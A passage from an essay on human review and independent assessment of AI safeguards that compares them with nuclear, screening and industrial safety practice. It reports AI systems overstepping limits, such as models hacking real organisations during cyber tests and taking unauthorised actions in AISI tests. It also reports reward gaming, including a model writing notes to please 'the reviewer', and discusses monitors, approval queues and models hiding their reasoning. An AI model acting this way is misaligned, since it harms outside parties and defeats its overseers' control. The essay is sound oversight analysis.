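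The size of the effect may not carry over to real work, because the AI product was simulated and was wrong far more often than a product in use should be. Other experiments point in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate than no advice did. It also notes that explanations of the machine's verdict do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong verdicts. A reviewer who reads a safety reasoner's fluent account of why a conversation is harmless may be misled in the same way.

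*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who are paid to finish many tasks quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few studies that found it among experts doing their real work found much weaker effects. The survey suggests many participants had no reason to check the advice properly. Even a well-trained misuse reviewer may be more like the online workers than the experts if they have to clear a fixed number of cases an hour.

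A developer can avoid the problem cheaply by having reviewers record their own judgement before the system shows them the classifier's.

### Do forecasters absorb the models' errors?

Spiro tried to find out whether people who are free to consult AI systems adopt the systems' errors, which experiments with planted mistakes don't show. He took 179 forecasting questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023, and tested whether the community had moved towards the language models' forecast.

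It had, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models both tend to move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so the community could have moved in the models' direction without any influence from them. Spiro therefore estimated both effects together:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient for the truth, β₁, was 0.061 and clearly above zero. The coefficient for the models, β₂, was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073, so the result is consistent with either no influence or a moderate one. Spiro calculates that his study had a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one he estimated, and that he would have needed about 500 questions for an 80% chance.

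The timing is another weakness. ChatGPT had been out for only two months when the second window opened, and the models whose forecasts Spiro used came out later. The study could detect whether early users had begun to think like later models, but it provides little evidence about people who use current ones. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their median forecast barely moves if only a few of them copy a model.

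Spiro's other result is more worrying because it suggests that people and models make some of the same mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, the subjects on which the community overestimated events were largely the same ones on which the models do, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But five subjects are very few, and the correlation was −0.28 after ChatGPT's release, a change that could easily be chance. If Spiro is right, a human reviewer can share a model's biases without having seen its verdict.

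### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening is a well-tested case of a person and an AI system doing the same safety job. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Even so, Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI program Transpara correctly classified about half of "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening. A second channel needs this ability to detect what the first did not, although the figure does not include false alarms, and some of these tumours may have been too small for anybody to see at the time of the scan.

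ScreenTrustCAD, a trial described in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, included 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every scan, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. A scan went to a consensus meeting if the AI's score passed a set limit, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus the AI did as well as two radiologists, within the trial's margin of 15%. All three readers together found more cancers than two radiologists did.

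In the MASAI trial, the AI read each scan first, then sent those with a high risk score to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also showed the radiologists what it had found. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, which cut the reading workload by 44.3%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the results for almost 106,000 women.

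| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it correctly cleared. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though the higher sensitivity is a good sign. Across 13 studies and 1.03 million scans, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found no difference in cancers detected (ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.07). The cautious conclusion is that AI can replace one of two readers without loss.

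Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the AI's findings, so automation bias could have affected them, but the trial found no overall harm. A likely reason is that every scan was read by at least one radiologist, including those the AI rated as low risk. In flag-based misuse review, by contrast, nobody reads what the classifier doesn't flag.

Human reviewers can't read every conversation on a chatbot with millions of users, but they might be able to for a small group, such as accounts with access to a more permissive biology setting. Cancer screening programmes also learn about many of their misses, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous help, the outcome rarely appears in the developer's records, so the developer has no equivalent of the interval-cancer rate unless outsiders report the harm.

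### What a person can check in time

The NRC counts a manual action as a backup only if operators can do it reliably and soon enough. The applicant must show this with a study of how people will perform the task, and must also write the action into the plant's procedures and train the operators. Comparing the time available with the time required is a major part of the assessment. When the NRC published draft guidance on this in 2009, commenters asked for more help with the uncertainty in both times, and the staff revised the text.

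With a chatbot, human reviewers often have no time to intervene. If a harmful answer gets past the automated layers, the user has it within seconds, and a reviewer who reads the conversation the next day can at most close the account to prevent further ones. The volume of flags adds to the delay. At two minutes each, the 10,950 flags in the earlier example would take 365 hours to review, or about 46 eight-hour shifts.

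Agents make the problem harder because their actions have direct effects. If an agent makes a tool call every ten seconds and keeps working while a person spends two minutes checking one, it makes about 12 more calls before the check is done. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour also runs while the agent keeps working, but it is automated and much faster than a person.

The developer can instead make the agent wait for approval. If a person checks every call, 100 calls take 13,000 seconds instead of 1,000. If only one call in 100 needs approval, the job takes 12% longer. That suits actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending money. A fixed rule should select these actions, because if a classifier selects them, the person again sees only what the classifier flags.

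The nuclear conditions on displays and controls apply well to human review of AI agents. The approver should see the actual tool call and the records it will change, because an agent that has misunderstood its task, or is hiding something, will also write a misleading summary. The stop control should work downstream of the agent, for instance by revoking its credentials at the payment system, since a message telling the agent to stop relies on the component that may have failed.

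Approvers also get used to saying yes. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions in a row is in a similar but more extreme position than the radiologists who had seen ten correct suggestions. Nuclear plants can time their operators' responses on a control-room simulator. A developer can similarly put known harmful actions into the approval queue, with the real effects disabled, and record how many the approvers stop and how long they take.

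## Who builds, trains and tests: independence between organisations

A developer that plants harmful actions in an approval queue has to decide who chooses them and who reports the results. If the team that built the queue does both, it will tend to plant the kinds of action it already expected. Industrial standards address this problem by specifying how independent a safety system's assessors must be from its builders. Separate programming teams serve a different purpose, which is to produce different versions of a program rather than to judge someone else's work.

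### The assessor's distance under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. It gives each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with higher levels for functions that have to remove more risk. At set points in a system's life, someone who did not do the work must review whether it meets the standard, which is called a functional safety assessment.

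Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes how these assessments work in the process industry. One or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site asking questions. They spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety requirements. Her sample checklist includes checking whether the designers placed voting channels on independent circuit cards. The industry's standard proposes five assessments over a system's life. It requires one before start-up and others at intervals during operation, for example every five years.

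The first part of IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of independence for the assessor in two tables. One bases the level on the consequences of an accident and covers phases such as hazard analysis and operation. The other bases it on the safety integrity level (SIL) and covers the design and building of the system.

| SIL | Consequence | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minor injury | independent person |
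| 2 | serious permanent injury, or one death | independent person or department |
| 3 | several deaths | independent department or organisation |
| 4 | very many deaths | independent organisation |

An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has separate management and resources. A unit of the same company can qualify as an independent organisation if it has its own management and resources and the right skills.

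Where the table allows two options, the standard favours the more independent assessor if the design is complex, the design or technology is new, or the developers lack experience with similar designs. All of these apply to AI safeguards. The testing company Intertek (2026) offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

A safeguard that stops an AI model from helping with pathogens belongs in the last row because of the possible consequences, so an independent organisation should assess it. An agent that mishandles customer records rarely injures anyone, so a competent person from another team might be enough to assess its safeguard.

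This is only an analogy because, as Lundteigen points out, the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions. One reason she gives is that a learned system's specification is implicit in its training data, so an assessor also has no complete list of requirements to check the system against. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests some ways forward, and a formal standard based on it is in preparation.

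### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The IEC scale measures distance on an organisation chart. IEEE 1012, the engineering association IEEE's standard for checking that systems meet their requirements and their users' needs, divides independence into three kinds:

- **Technical independence** means that the checkers took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system should solve it, and use their own tools where they can.
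- **Managerial independence** means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the one running the project. They decide what to test, how and when, and they can report their findings without the developer's approval.
- **Financial independence** means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget, so it can't stop an awkward test by cutting the money.

IEEE (2012) gives these definitions in an annex labelled "informative", so they are guidance, not a requirement. The annex also lists five ways to organise the checking. The "classical" form is fully independent in all three respects. In the "embedded" form, the developer's own staff work alongside the project team, and independence is minimal in all three. AI companies now use "embedded" for outside evaluators who work inside a developer. Under the right terms, these evaluators could be far more independent than those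 in IEEE's embedded form.

### Several teams in one company

Model trainers, safeguard developers and in-house red teams (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) work for the same company, and they usually share a launch date and a lot of code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the practical effects.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, to work on safeguards and security. Each team could return to its earlier work after meeting strict exit criteria. These researchers know things that an outsider would need months to learn. But a researcher who assessed a model they had helped to train would not meet even the lowest IEC level of independence. Anthropic does not say whether this happened.

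The schedule also affected checking. Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The owners repaired their own environments, and each one then had to pass a rebuilt review before it could be used in training again. This review resembles the mandatory assessment before a plant starts up, although Anthropic does not say how independent the reviewers were of the owners.

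Even a separate reviewer can be too willing to accept the builder's view. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which makes the check more independent. It also expects monitoring staff to work more closely with environment owners. This makes the check more accurate but less independent, because the reviewers will learn to see an environment as its owner does.

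More subtly, faults in the shared software for training environments had exposed the model's chain of thought to training in a fraction of runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. OpenAI's misalignment monitor, for example, depends on that reasoning. A fault in the trainers' code can therefore weaken a safeguard that another team built, even if the two teams share no code. Preckshot's method would require an analyst to treat the two as dependent.

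Red-team findings create a harder conflict. When someone discovers an attack, the developer wants to train every layer against it rather than leave a known weakness in one. But the layers then share any gaps in the red team's findings. This is a risk for Anthropic's classifier and activation probe, which were trained on the same exchanges.

A developer can train its safeguard layers on a shared pool of attacks and still test them independently. Suppose a red team has collected 1,000 successful attacks and an outside party keeps 200 of them secret, warning the developer only if one is dangerous enough to need an immediate fix. If the retrained layers catch 95% of the 800 attacks they learned from but only 60% of the other 200, the developer should expect a catch rate closer to 60% against future attacks.

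### Four developers, one contractor

Hiring an outside tester should give a developer more independence, but in 2026 four large developers learned that a tester they shared had made the same mistake for all of them.

The tester was Irregular, an Israeli start-up founded in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million in venture capital. It measures how dangerous a model's hacking skills are with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. Developers switch off many of their usual safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full ability, so safety depends on containing the model within the test environment.

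Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) names Irregular as the company's partner in all three incidents. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Claude models then entered the systems of three real organisations, in most cases treating them as part of the exercise. The other developers' statements describe the same arrangement.

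| Developer | Outside organisations entered | How the developer learned | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3, from April | its own review of old transcripts, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | 3, in May | notified in late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular told it about related incidents at other laboratories in the same testing environment. Hamit (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* Google's confirmation and Irregular's statement that the same security issues caused the Gemini incidents.

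Irregular describes the fault more narrowly than Anthropic does. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, whose fictional company turned out to share its name with a real internet domain. Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which had the name problem. All three had an open connection to the internet, so that fault is probably the better candidate for the common cause.

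The developers' accounts also differ on who was to blame. Anthropic calls the open connection a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says it will fix the problem as if the responsibility were its own. Sabin cites an unnamed source who said the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards. If that is right, the mistake arose from incomplete coordination between the organisations, which let each assume that the other had checked.

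Few of the checks that might have caught it were in place. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Nobody had verified that the machines were cut off, and reviewers generally read only a sample of the evaluation transcripts. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random 5% sample would have had a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate hacking a model does during such a test. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

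The shared contractor therefore explains why four developers had the same accident within a few months. It doesn't explain a separate case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which ran its own tests and gave the models internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic confirms that its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

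In both cases, though, the developers' usual classifiers were off and the prompts did not say clearly what the models must leave alone. Anthropic also blames the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Changing contractors would have removed only one of these causes.

Developers use a contractor's test results to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. If the tests miss a dangerous skill, every developer that relies on them may underestimate it, and there would be no intrusion to alert them to the mistake.

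Sharing a contractor did have one advantage. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on Monday 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If the four developers had used separate contractors, each might have had to find its own problem.

### Who decides what becomes public

The incidents also show that a paid tester has little managerial independence. Irregular writes that it waited to publish its report until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. In August, a spokesperson declined to go into details when asked whether other clients were affected, as Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google already knew about its own incidents by then but had decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked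 three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper report.

Some limits on what a contractor can publish are reasonable. A contractor that published its clients' accidents without warning might endanger organisations whose systems were still vulnerable, and would soon have no clients. But under IEEE's definition, a checker should be able to report without the developer's approval. In NASA's handbook, independent checkers give their conclusions to both the project team and other stakeholders.

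Irregular's report also gives outsiders little to verify. The Record quotes an academic, Woodward, who criticised the report for lacking dates, named owners for the corrective work and criteria for judging improvement.

The contractor, Irregular, also gets its deadlines from its customers. It says it typically has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations or more on several models. A tester that controlled its own schedule could say that three days was not enough.

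### Scoring the remedies

The most substantial outside check so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had no connection with Irregular. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

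noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR did the work without payment. That protects it from financial pressure by OpenAI, though it also means that METR's own budget limits how long it can stay.

METR's managerial independence was less complete. OpenAI controlled access to the building and the records, and could redact the report. METR states that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI (2026) had said beforehand that the outside researchers would publish the terms and scope of their engagement. This is a useful rule for any such investigation because it lets readers see what the investigators were not allowed to do.

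The evidence also came from OpenAI's systems. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so an investigator can't assume such records show what really happened. Network logs kept by someone outside OpenAI would have been a separate source of evidence.

In its July statement, Anthropic said it was discussing a review of its incidents by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. At the end of August, the review was still a plan.

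Two broader promises followed in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

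The table scores these arrangements on IEEE's three kinds of independence. The scores are judgements, and the last row shows a hypothetical arrangement for comparison.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safeguard or red team | partial | weak | none |
| Contractor hired by the developer, such as Irregular | fairly strong | weak | weak |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | strong, but on OpenAI's records | partial | strong |
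| METR's planned review for Anthropic | potentially strong | depends on the terms | depends on the terms |
| Embedded outside evaluators | partial to strong | depends on the right to publish | depends on who pays |
| External auditor under the accord | potentially strong | weak without enforcement | weak if the company pays |
| Auditor chosen by a public body and paid from a levy | potentially strong | strong | strong |

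Embedded evaluators would see more than a visiting investigator, because they would be there before an accident. They would also share offices, tools and probably friendships with the people they evaluate. A fixed term and a rule against taking a job with the developer soon afterwards would help protect their independence. The most important condition is that evaluators can publish a warning even if the developer objects, after a short delay to protect third parties.

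Audits under the accord could repeat the Irregular problem on a larger scale. Four of the accord's six signatories had used Irregular. If the signatories also hire the same one or two audit firms, those firms' checklists become another common cause of failure, because a danger missing from them would go unexamined at every company.

The arrangement in the last row resembles nuclear licensing, where reactor owners pay fees to the NRC but can't choose their reviewers or cut the regulator's budget. A state or national audit law could copy this. The law's value would depend much more on who picks and pays the auditor than on how often it requires an audit.

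Anthropic's other remedy is a set of rules for every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. The testing environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The prompt should state which targets and actions are off limits, as instructions, not as claims about the environment. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds. These rules address the faults Anthropic found and supply the missing layers. They do not add independence, because the developer writes them for its checkers. That is acceptable for containment, but a developer should not write rules about which dangers the tester looks for.

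### What insiders know

Outsiders know less about a model than the people who trained it, and only insiders can see some faults. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, and discarded three days of training. An outside assessor visiting every few months would not have seen the behaviour until long after it had become part of the model.

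A full investigation also needs inside knowledge. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to determine whether particular training runs caused an incident and whether the developer's planned fixes address that cause, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months. In six days, three visitors can reconstruct what agents did, but they can hardly trace the behaviour through a training system that took the company's own engineers a month to overhaul.

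Separation also slows repair. AISI detected the unusual activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI says it heard from the institute on 3 August. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular three days later. The misunderstanding about internet access also resulted from separation, because a single team would have been less likely to hold two different beliefs about its own network.

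These are good arguments against having outsiders do everything, but weaker ones against having them judge the result. In the industrial assessment that Lundteigen describes, the assessor reports findings and names who has to follow them up, and the project's own engineers make the repairs. The assessor needs to understand the system well enough to find what the engineers overlooked, but doesn't need to be able to rebuild it.

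Developers and testers therefore need to share some information and keep other information separate. Both should know exactly how the test network is set up and which systems the model may access, and each should check separately that the connection to the outside is closed. The tester alone should control its unpublished test questions, its scoring and what it reports. Irregular and its customers did nearly the opposite. They were unclear with each other about the network, when agreement would have prevented an accident, and they coordinated closely on disclosure, although the public would have benefited from a tester that could report independently.
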